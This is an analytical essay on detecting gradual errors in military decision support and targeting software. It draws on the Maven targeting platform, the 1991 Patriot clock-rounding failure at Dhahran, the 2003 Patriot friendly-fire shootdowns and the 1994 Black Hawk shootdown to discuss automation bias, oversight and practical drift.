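# Detecting gradual errors in human-machine military decision support

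## Obvious failures and gradual errors in military decision support

A decision support system is software that gives people analyses, rankings or recommendations and leaves the formal decision to them. Armed forces use such systems to manage supplies, plan operations and, increasingly, choose whom and what to attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the 1970s, when developers relied on intricate decision trees. Many newer systems learn patterns from data instead. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), contrasts rule-based software, which always returns the same output for the same input, with software that labels an object a missile because it resembles the missiles in its training data. Mistakes are harder to find in the second kind because nobody wrote down the patterns it learned, whereas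 an engineer can read a faulty rule.

Some failures of military decision support systems are obvious to everyone within minutes. Others shift many decisions slightly, and each decision still looks reasonable to the officer who signs it. These gradual errors are harder to find and to attribute to the software, the data or the people.

### What the software does in the targeting process

The targeting process starts with collecting intelligence, then moves to nominating and approving a target, striking it, and assessing the effect. Military doctrines differ in how they divide this process into phases. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result.

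Software support for setting goals is, in their view, still mostly an aspiration. Software shapes the choice most during target identification. It can compare a person's movements and contacts with those of known suspects, add that person to a list, rank the list, suggest a munition and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. During the mission it can track the target and show which weapons are within reach. Afterwards it can help staff judge the damage. In practice the phases overlap and sometimes run at the same time.

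Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical strike decision in *AI Decision Support Systems*. The software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and a damage estimate. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only what is already in the area. The software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and revises the damage estimate, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh the added risk against the chance of escape. People make every formal decision, but they do so using the list and options that the software put together.

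The Maven Smart System is the Palantir platform US forces use to combine intelligence and manage targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around a possible target in live video. In the same interface, the user selects the target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the effect. The platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the number of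 users had doubled since January and that the platform had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war against Iran, or about 340 a day. The Marine Corps is widening its own access (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Palantir says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets (Newsmax, 2026, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*).

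### What counts as an error

The most useful way to identify an error is to compare the decision with what the same people would have decided with correct information. Outcomes alone are a poor guide because a munition can malfunction after a sound decision, and a badly chosen site can turn out by luck to be an arms depot. The software's output alone is also a poor guide because an analyst can reject a false identification and still make the right decision. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a false identification by a decision support system causes harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it.

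"Correct information" has to include how reliable the advice is. If a commander knowingly accepts a list with many innocent people on it, others can object on legal or moral grounds, but the software has not misled him. If he accepts the list only because he believes it is twice as accurate as it is, that is an error in the sense meant here. The comparison also has to use a fixed standard of evidence, the one set by the staff's orders. If the staff have gradually come to accept weaker evidence, a comparison that uses their current standard will not detect the change.

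An overt failure is an error whose effect is immediately visible and plainly wrong. For example, on 23 March 2003 a ground-based Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members (Small Wars Journal, 2025). A gradual error builds up over time or shifts many decisions slightly, so that no single decision looks wrong. Even a small shift can matter, since a 1% error rate across 13,000 targets would mean 130 errors.

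Officials often cite human approval as the safeguard. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," wrote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, in a post quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Human approval is a good safeguard against a machine firing by itself, but a much weaker one against gradual error, because the decisions that make up a gradual error are ones a conscientious person would approve on the information in front of them. The main US directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision support systems, a gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute to the same faith in human approval.

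### Four conditions for catching an error

People are likely to catch an error and trace it when four conditions hold:

- its effect is visible;
- someone knows what the right answer was;
- that knowledge arrives soon enough to act on;
- only a few causes could have produced it.

This is a working scheme, not an experimental finding, but the literature on military AI gives reasons to take each condition seriously.

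Operators can sometimes easily see that a system has got worse, and sometimes cannot, according to Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*. Blanchard and Bruun add that people may notice some faults only after significant harm.

If software labels a vehicle an enemy tank, someone can in principle check whether the label is right, and engineers can then retrain the model. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College's press, makes this point and treats language models that analyse intelligence or plan operations as a different and harder problem. War provides few verified outcomes, meaning cases in which someone later established the right answer independently of the system. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that developers have adequately validated few tactical or operational models other than those built on physics.

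Feedback does not always reach the people who could use it. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, has run inside Maven. An Anthropic official told Defense One (2026) that the company had not validated the model for compiling target lists and had no way of knowing how the military used it. The company learned only afterwards that planners had used its tools for the raid into Venezuela on 3 January 2026. The damage assessment in the last phase of the targeting process also provides limited feedback, because it mainly establishes whether the strike had its intended effect. A strike that destroys the wrong building can therefore count as a success.

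*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) observes that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, while AI failures can depend on context. The ICRC adds that a complex system can merge several analyses into one output, and that an early mistake can carry through every later step. With 179 data sources feeding the system, knowing that its output was wrong does little to identify the cause.

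Two invented cases show how much obvious failures and gradual errors can differ. In the first, an air defence system labels a friendly transport plane as hostile and the crew shoots it down. In the second, software scores warehouses for signs that they hold weapons, and an update makes it give slightly too much weight to night-time truck traffic. Over three months, staff review 1,000 warehouses and approve strikes on 230. With correct scores, they would have approved 200. Every file contains a satellite image and records of trucks and phone contacts, and nothing in the extra 30 files distinguishes them from the rest.

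| Condition | The transport plane | The 30 extra warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Visible effect | Wreckage and a missing crew | Ruined buildings that look like any successful strike |
| Known right answer | The flight plan identifies the plane | Nobody on the attacking side can see what the buildings held |
| Timely feedback | Within minutes | After the war, or never |
| Few possible causes | One radar track, one label, one crew | The update, the harvest season, extra drones, new analysts or a change in enemy habits |

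The total number of strikes might not even change. If the update had added 30 food depots to the list and removed 30 real arms stores, the staff would still have approved 200 strikes, and anyone watching the monthly count would have seen no change.

Real cases don't fit this distinction neatly. The inquiry into the Tornado found more than one cause, with faults in identification logic, procedures and equipment, though its members had only one engagement to reconstruct. A gradual error can also meet some of the conditions late, for instance if troops take the town and open the remaining warehouses.

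### Where a gradual error enters

A gradual error can come from the input data, the model, the threshold, how the advice is presented, or the habits of the people who receive it.

Input data can be old, mislabelled or badly translated. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through of an attack, describes an analyst who receives an intercepted text in a dialect she does not speak. The duty translator is away, so she relies on a machine translation, and two words in it trigger an emergency procedure. A bad translation like this would be a gradual error, rather than a single mistake, if the tool regularly made messages in that dialect sound more threatening than they are, and it would affect everyone who speaks the dialect.

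The model can be wrong even when the data are sound, most often because conditions have changed since its training. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that learns to find flooded buildings in images of Houston and may do badly on images of Germany or Russia. A model can also report high confidence when it is usually wrong. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental target-recognition program whose real success rate fell to about 25 percent after a subtle change in conditions. Models can also learn a slightly wrong goal. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine one that learns to prioritise low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Each recommendation would hold up when checked, but the campaign would gradually shift towards less important targets.

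The threshold is the score at or above which a system flags a person or place. In the Airwars story, the software rates residents from 1 to 10 and classes anyone at seven or higher as a member of the opposing army. Suppose that 10,000 residents have no part in the fighting and the system flags 1 percent of them, or 100 people. That 1 percent is the false positive rate, the share of people who are not legitimate targets but whom the system flags anyway. Lowering the threshold until the rate reaches 2 percent would raise the number to 200. The system would still clear 98 of every 100 uninvolved residents instead of 99, so a test report would look much the same. The system will also flag more people at the same threshold if new sensors collect more data on everyone and scores gradually rise.

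Blanchard and Bruun note that software that ranks targets influences which ones the user looks at and focuses on. An accurate file ranked fortieth may go unread. The ICRC is more worried about the merging of steps, which can leave a person with nothing to do but approve or reject a finished plan. These systems also save labor. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what took 2,000 in 2003. But with a smaller team, fewer people handle the material before approval, so there are fewer chances for one of them to notice something odd.

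Human habit is the hardest entry point to separate from the others. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to rely on the absence of an alert, despite other available evidence. The ICRC expects it to be worse when the output fits what the user already believed. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the machine raised no alert. Despite its name, an omission error in targeting may well end in a strike. For example, the display shows no civilians near a building, and the officer does not look at the drone footage that shows them walking there. Experiments such as the target-identification task in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) test trust in machine advice, but under laboratory conditions.

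Time pressure reinforces the habit. The Airwars analyst has three minutes to review the evidence behind a score of seven, so she skips part of it and confirms the score. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that people who defer to the software for long enough lose the skill to make the assessment without it, so they might be unable to check its advice even if they wanted to.

### The cases nobody found

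Almost every case on record, such as the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, ended in visible harm or a near miss, because those outcomes lead to investigations. Undiscovered errors are missing from the record. They are unlikely to be a random sample of all errors, since the four conditions that let people catch an error also determine whether it is recorded.

The record of known cases can greatly understate the share of errors that are gradual. Suppose that ten overt failures and 200 gradual errors occur, and that investigators find nine of the overt failures and two of the gradual errors. A careful reader of those eleven cases would conclude that these systems mostly fail overtly, although about 95 percent of the errors were gradual. Researchers can therefore use known cases to learn how errors arise and how people found them, but not to estimate how common gradual errors are, and an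 absence of known cases is not much evidence that a system is sound. The record probably also underrepresents real targets that the software ranked too low, because those errors leave nothing to investigate, whereas a strike on the wrong building leaves rubble and witnesses.

Published performance figures do little to fill the gap. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), the Pentagon AI chief's testimony to a House subcommittee, credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley does not say how many of those targets were the right ones. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, urges units to document system flaws and user mistakes much as the services already report mishaps. That would enlarge the record considerably, but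 it would still leave out errors that nobody noticed.

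## The Patriot missile battery whose clock ran late, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery guarding the nearby air base should have engaged the missile but never fired. Its computer had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart, and a tiny error in its timekeeping had grown until the radar looked in the wrong place. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated federal programmes for Congress, traced the failure to this error. Outsiders learned of this gradual error because it ended in a disaster.

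A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies a target and an operator has to authorise the launch, so Patriot works as a decision support system. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Crews used automatic mode against Scuds because these ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through every step.

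### How a rounding error became a third of a second

The computer measured time since its last restart by counting tenths of a second. The software multiplied this count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds, which introduced the error.

Computers store numbers in binary, where the places after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on. No finite sum of those fractions equals one tenth, just as no finite decimal equals one third. In binary, one tenth is 0.0001100110011..., with 0011 repeating forever, so a computer has to cut it off. The Patriot computer, a 1970s design, did its arithmetic in 24-bit registers, so its value for one tenth was slightly too small.

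In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), Robert Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, calculated how much too small the stored value of 0.1 was. GAO's figures fit a value that keeps the first 23 binary digits after the point and drops the rest, which loses 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.000000095 seconds, per count. *The Patriot Missile Failure*, a common teaching text, says the value was cut after 24 digits, but that would have produced an error of only 0.13 seconds after 100 hours, too small to match GAO's figures.

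One hundred hours contain 3.6 million tenths of a second. Multiplying that by 0.0000000954 gives about 0.343 seconds, which agrees with GAO's result. The errors in seconds and metres in the table below are GAO's. The percentages are extrapolated from a 20 percent shift that Israeli crews recorded after eight hours.

| Hours since restart | Counts | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search zone (metres) | Shift as a share of the zone |
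|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 1,728,000 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 2,592,000 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

All six clock errors are right to the fourth decimal place, but GAO's computer reading for 100 hours ends in .6667 seconds when it should be 359,999.6567 (360,000 minus 0.3433). The shifts in metres also imply a Scud travelling at about 2,000 metres a second, whereas the speed GAO quotes, 3,750 miles an hour, is about 1,680. At the quoted speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 576 metres instead of 687. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion, because the point at which tracking fails depends on the percentages. The 687 metres is a calculation from the running time, since US batteries were not recording data.

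### Why the radar lost the Scud and the crew saw nothing wrong

To confirm a Scud, Patriot's radar first searched its whole beam. When it detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the object would be next. It then calculated a zone around that point, called the range gate. On the next look, the system processed only what was inside the gate. If the object was there, the system treated it as a Scud and tracked it.

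The system is most likely to track a missile when the missile is in the centre of the gate. Patriot officials told GAO that tracking would fail once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which puts the missile at the edge. The gate shifts that far after about 20 hours. After 100 hours it had shifted by two and a half times its own length.

The gate also hid the error from the crew. It was meant to filter out irrelevant objects, but once it had shifted far enough, it filtered out real Scuds too. The computer could not detect this from its own figures, because it calculated the gate's position from the same faulty time. GAO describes no alarm for a misplaced gate. A crew whose system had just discarded a Scud would have seen much the same screen as a crew with nothing to track. The crew relied on the system to show them incoming Scuds, but this was probably not automation bias, since GAO doesn't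 mention any other evidence that they ignored.

### How a partial correction made the error matter

The clock error alone does not explain the miss, as Skeel pointed out. The computer predicts a missile's path using the time between two radar pulses, not the time since the last restart. If both times are a third of a second late, the delay cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres.

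An improvement to the software stopped the timing errors from cancelling. Programmers had written the original code some 20 years earlier for a system first intended to shoot down aircraft. To cope with much faster ballistic missiles, programmers later added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but they did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. As a result, the computer sometimes subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

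Suppose the first pulse comes exactly 100 hours after a restart and the second comes one second later. The old conversion gives 359,999.6567 seconds for the first pulse, and the new one gives 360,001 for the second. The computer calculates an interval of 1.3433 seconds instead of one second and places the gate about a third of a second ahead of the Scud. The system would have worked better if it had used the old conversion everywhere instead of the new one in some places.

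Skeel attributes this explanation to "further inquiries" without naming the people he asked, and GAO does not mention the mixture of old and new conversions. Skeel's account is still more convincing, because GAO's does not explain why the errors did not cancel.

### Two weeks of warnings

Israeli crews found the problem first because they recorded data from the system. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders didn't attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February 1991 the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received data showing the 20 percent shift after eight hours of operation.

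The office confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February, five days later. So this gradual error was fairly easy to trace once someone had recorded it, but getting the correction to the people who needed it took longer.

Army officials considered the Israeli case unusual because they assumed that other crews did not run their batteries continuously for eight hours or more. Patriot's designers had expected batteries to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries generally stayed in fixed positions to protect bases and cities. The officials did not use the Israeli data to work out when tracking would fail, although the calculation is simple. If the gate shifts by 20 percent in 8 hours and the shift grows steadily, it reaches 50 percent in 20 hours.

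On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and said new software was coming, but it did not specify how long was too long. The battery at Dhahran must have started its final run at about that time or slightly earlier, since the attack came a little over four days later. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have taken at most four and a half minutes a day and kept the shift to about 20 percent. The crew could have done that without new software if the warning had included a time limit.

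The Scud struck on 25 February. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day, ten days after its release. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. The press did not report until May that Army investigators had concluded the computer was at fault (Los Angeles Times, *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, 1991).

A restart would have let the battery engage the Scud but might not have saved the soldiers. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriot missiles could hit Scuds at all. Those doubts also matter because the Army left the war convinced that Patriot had done well.

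### Patriot shoots down two friendly aircraft, 2003

In Hawley's view, the Army's satisfaction with Patriot in 1991 led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in its automatic mode. His 1992 paper summarised the research on people and automation and applied it to air defence. His conversations with the Army's system and training developers "got nowhere". The Army next used Patriot in combat in Iraq in 2003, and this time the system's failures were overt.

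In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw the British Tornado, which was descending to its base, displayed as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar) coming straight towards them. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, listed eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's flight path matched them. The aircraft's IFF system, which identifies it as friendly by answering radio queries, had probably lost power without warning the Tornado's crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew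 had only a limited view of other aircraft in the area.

They had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command gave a narrower explanation, which shows that investigators can disagree about the causes of even a single, highly visible engagement. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF failure and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

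After the loss, Army batteries quickly switched their launchers to standby, so that a system in automatic mode could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a chance to check each target again. On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado loss, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, there was no missile, and electromagnetic interference had produced the track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker then found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

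The standby rule was another partial correction. It changed when the system could fire but not how it classified targets, and it gave a routine order the same effect as permission to shoot. The rule did not cause this loss, since a system with its launchers at ready would presumably have fired at the same false track sooner.

Central Command's account differs on the order given. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to the official summary, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because their reports matched. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain why the operators mistook a plane for a missile. Hawley, who led the Army's later effort to improve operators' vigilance, does offer an explanation, but he published his account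 14 years after the event. Both accounts agree that the people involved believed there was a missile when there was none. The matching reports were weaker evidence than they seemed, because both batteries relied on the same kind of radar and software.

The Navy knew immediately that it had lost an aircraft, but it did not know why. Early reports conflicted over whether Iraqi or friendly fire was responsible, and Central Command took days to say that it suspected a Patriot, according to CBS News. The summary of the investigation came out more than 20 months later. Similar confusion followed the loss of three US F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) describes how early accounts blamed either a Kuwaiti Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter.

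### Trust in the system

Investigators repeatedly found that the Army had taught operators to trust Patriot. The British inquiry found that crews also learned to react quickly and engage early, and had little practice in recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, described a largely automatic procedure suited to a heavy missile attack but not to the war in Iraq. Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles there, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,500 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low rate of misidentification could lead to deaths.

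The training had also affected what operators could do without the computer. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that operators had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills needed to track other air traffic had "atrophied". This gradual change in human practice went uncorrected until aircraft were lost. A similar kind of change preceded the Army's loss of two Black Hawk helicopters in 1994.

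Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat the Patriot cases as an example of an organisation building automation bias into its own rules. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. They note that in some of the 2003 incidents a person had to confirm the engagement and did so against a misidentified track. Hawley similarly argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

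This diagnosis fits the training better than it fits the decision of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the crew had very little evidence besides the computer's classification. The missing IFF reply supported that classification, and the crew's communications were poor. The inquiries could not separate the effects of too much trust from those of too little information, as laboratory experiments can. More scepticism might have led the crew to wait, but it would not have been enough to identify the aircraft.

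An organisation that is sceptical of automation can still make such errors. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, an air defence system with similar automatic functions. Navy training gives more weight to human judgement and warns that parts of the system can fail. Nevertheless, in 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes used Aegis to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

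### Why the failures continued

The 2003 cases meet most of the conditions for catching an error, because the wreckage was visible, the right answer was available and the feedback was quick. But noticing the first failure was not enough to fix it, and the Army's Patriots shot down a second friendly aircraft while the correction for the first was in force.

Several of the underlying problems were already known. The encrypted IFF system had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the support to fix it. When an officer on the Army's investigating team read Hawley's 1992 paper, he told Hawley that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

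After the second loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign. But approval could easily take longer than a ballistic missile's flight, so the rule also removed most of the protection Patriot was meant to provide. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

The Army made lasting changes by accepting that the system could be wrong, adding oversight of engagement decisions and teaching operators to question the computer's classifications. By Hawley's account in 2017, however, it had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley also reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of upgraded Patriot software, especially when events departed from the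 script. Outside the Patriot program, a Navy investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the cruiser USS Gettysburg's downing of a US F/A-18 in December 2024, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

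## The shooting down of two Black Hawk helicopters, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing all 26 people aboard. TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* ranks it as the deadliest friendly-fire incident involving US military aircraft since the Cold War. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft used to track and direct other aircraft, was supervising the airspace, and some of its controllers knew the helicopters were there. The gradual error in this case was mostly in people's habits and in rules that were no longer consistent with one another, whereas the Patriot's in 1991 was inside the machine.

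All the aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which the United States and its allies began in April 1991 to protect Kurds in northern Iraq. Fighters kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. Army helicopters carried supplies and officials to Zakhu, a town near the Turkish border, and sometimes further into the zone.

### What happened on 14 April

The Black Hawks entered the zone about an hour before the F-15s, landed at Zakhu and took off again for Irbil, a city much deeper in the zone. They reported this to the AWACS. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (2002), the controller who took the call did not recognise the code word for Irbil, did not look it up, and thought the helicopters would stay near the border. When the helicopters flew among mountains, their radar returns faded and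 the label that marked them as helicopters disappeared from the AWACS screens. Captain Jim Wang, the senior director, later said that the crew assumed the helicopters had landed, and that dropping the label was more accurate than showing a position nobody could confirm. Without the label, the crew had no visual reminder that friendly helicopters were in the zone.

The F-15s were to search the zone before other aircraft entered it, and nobody had told their pilots about the helicopters. Two minutes after entering, the lead pilot's radar detected something flying low and slow. He reported it to the AWACS crew twice. The first time, they replied that they had no radar contact there. The second time, a controller confirmed a contact but did not mention that it might be friendly. The lead pilot also queried the contact's IFF system. He got no reply in Mode I, the general identification signal.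 In Mode IV, which is more secure, he got a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing.

The lead pilot then flew past to look. He told investigators for *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), GAO's review for Congress of the military's inquiries, that he saw the helicopters for three or four seconds. He mistook them for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks that resembled the Hind's wing-mounted weapons, and none of his training pictures showed Black Hawks with these tanks. He asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman answered "Tally two". The wingman later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as agreement, and each of them fired one missile.

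### How the safeguards had weakened

The operation had run for more than 1,000 days without a major accident. Over that time its safeguards had weakened one by one, usually for reasons that made sense to the people involved.

A daily tasking order listed for aircrews who would be flying, when, and with which identification codes. It gave no times for the Black Hawks, only the words "as required", because Army crews responded to needs that changed daily. The leader of an F-16 squadron obtained the helicopter schedules himself, since his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet the helicopters. The F-15s did not fly such missions, so their leader had less reason to ask. Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, the operation's US commander, also flew F-16s. He saw the schedules at F-16 briefings and wrongly assumed that every squadron received them. The helicopter detachment had sent nobody to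 the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months, which was a better warning of the problem.

The rules required fighters to search the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. Because the helicopters flew to Zakhu so often, commanders exempted them from this rule but did not tell the F-15 pilots. The F-15 pilots therefore had good reason to think that any helicopter they met was not allied. The clearest warning came in October 1993, six months before the shootdown, when helicopter pilots complained that fighters were too often locking radar onto them, as a pilot does before firing. They said they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters.

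The services had modernised their radios at different times, so the F-15s had a new jam-resistant type and the Black Hawks did not. The helicopters also stayed on the frequency meant for flights on their way to the zone. Staff had presented this to Pilkington as a safety measure because of the helicopters' older radios. Under the airspace rules, F-15 pilots had to switch to an ordinary radio mode when talking to several listed types of aircraft without the new equipment, but Black Hawks were not on the list. Despite the October complaint, the helicopters got new radios only after the shootdown.

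Aircraft also had to change their Mode I code on entering the zone, but the helicopter crews apparently did not know this. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely kept the outside code and that nobody had corrected them, so they had no sign that it was wrong. Keeping one code was simpler and had never caused them any trouble. The wrong code may not have mattered on 14 April either. The president of the Air Force's accident investigation board blamed it for the missing Mode I reply, but GAO agreed with a later Air Force analysis that, with the settings the pilots described, the F-15s should have displayed a reply whatever the code. Leveson and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a finding about Mode IV, whose failure neither the board nor GAO could explain.

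On the AWACS, one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled those inside it. Crews had stopped passing helicopters from the first to the second. Most helicopter flights made only short visits and stayed close to the border, so two handovers seemed a waste of effort. No written guidance covered helicopters in the zone. As long as the flights were short, nothing showed that the habit was unsafe. In the board president's opinion, which GAO reprinted, AWACS crews did not routinely monitor the Black Hawks or tell other aircraft about them. The crew on 14 April was working together for the first time. Two experienced staff were aboard to explain local practice, but one was on a break in the galley and the other was napping.

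As a last safeguard, pilots had to report any unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, an officer on the AWACS who could stop an attack. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored this officer's orders to break off an interception. The director of operations told the F-15 detachment's representative that the officer's decisions were final, but the accident board never learned of this. Rivalry also gave the pilots a reason to hurry, since two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later and F-16s had scored the operation's only previous fighter kill. Training did not help. Eflein, in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, quotes the Air Force Secretary's assurance in 1993 that for such missions "pre-mission briefings are sufficient". The board found that some aircrews had come to understand the rules of engagement in an over-simplified form.

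### Practical drift, step by step

Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, studied the shootdown in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He called the process behind it practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". In this case it went roughly as follows:

1. Planners wrote rules for the whole operation, including the days when helicopters and fighters would depend on each other.
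2. On most days the two hardly met. Some rules cost a group time and seemed to achieve nothing, so the group found a quicker way.
3. Nothing went wrong. The quicker way became normal, and newcomers learned it from colleagues.
4. Other groups made their own changes, and each still expected the rest to follow the written rules.
5. One day the groups did depend on each other, and each relied on a safeguard that another had dropped.

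The fourth step is the dangerous one. The F-15 pilots believed that no friendly helicopters were in the zone. The Airborne Command Element expected the pilots to ask him before they fired. Pilkington thought the AWACS monitored helicopters properly, partly because it had seemed to when he flew as a passenger. Each of these beliefs would have been reasonable if everyone else had been following the rules.

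But several of the weaknesses do not fit Snook's definition. Commanders approved the exemption from the search and knew about the helicopters' radio frequency. The tasking order itself contained the words "as required". Only the wrong code, the failure to report and, less clearly, the missing handover departed from written procedure.

### Leveson's analysis of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, explains accidents in terms of control instead of habit. In her model, an accident happens because an organisation fails to enforce the limits that keep it safe. The analyst lists the levels of authority, here from the Joint Chiefs of Staff down to the pilots, and identifies the limits each level had to enforce. The F-15 pilots had to know which aircraft were in the zone and whether they belonged there, and to follow the rules of engagement before firing. The senior commanders had to check,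 among other things, that local shortcuts stayed within safe bounds. The analyst then asks why each level failed, for example because someone misunderstood the situation, received no feedback, or shared a duty that nobody had clearly divided.

This approach covers weaknesses that drift leaves out. For instance, when the operation's mission changed in September 1991, a reorganisation abolished the post responsible for coordination between the Army's helicopter headquarters and the Air Force staff. Nobody replaced the post or updated the operations plan. This gap resulted from a decision by superiors rather than from habits that grew among their subordinates. Leveson and colleagues also point out that Pilkington had no formal audits to correct his impressions.

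The two accounts disagree about why the helicopters were not handed over. Snook attributes this to a broken computer terminal that interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers did not normally hand over helicopters, even when they sat side by side. Their explanation is more convincing because this habit existed before the terminal broke, although controllers sitting side by side might still have mentioned the helicopters to each other.

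The difference matters for prevention. An inspector who only checked whether people followed the rules would have caught the wrong code but approved the tasking order and the radio list. Leveson's method would have led the inspector to check whether the rules worked together. But the method finds a failure at almost every level and gives little help in deciding which mattered most.

### Whom the Air Force held responsible

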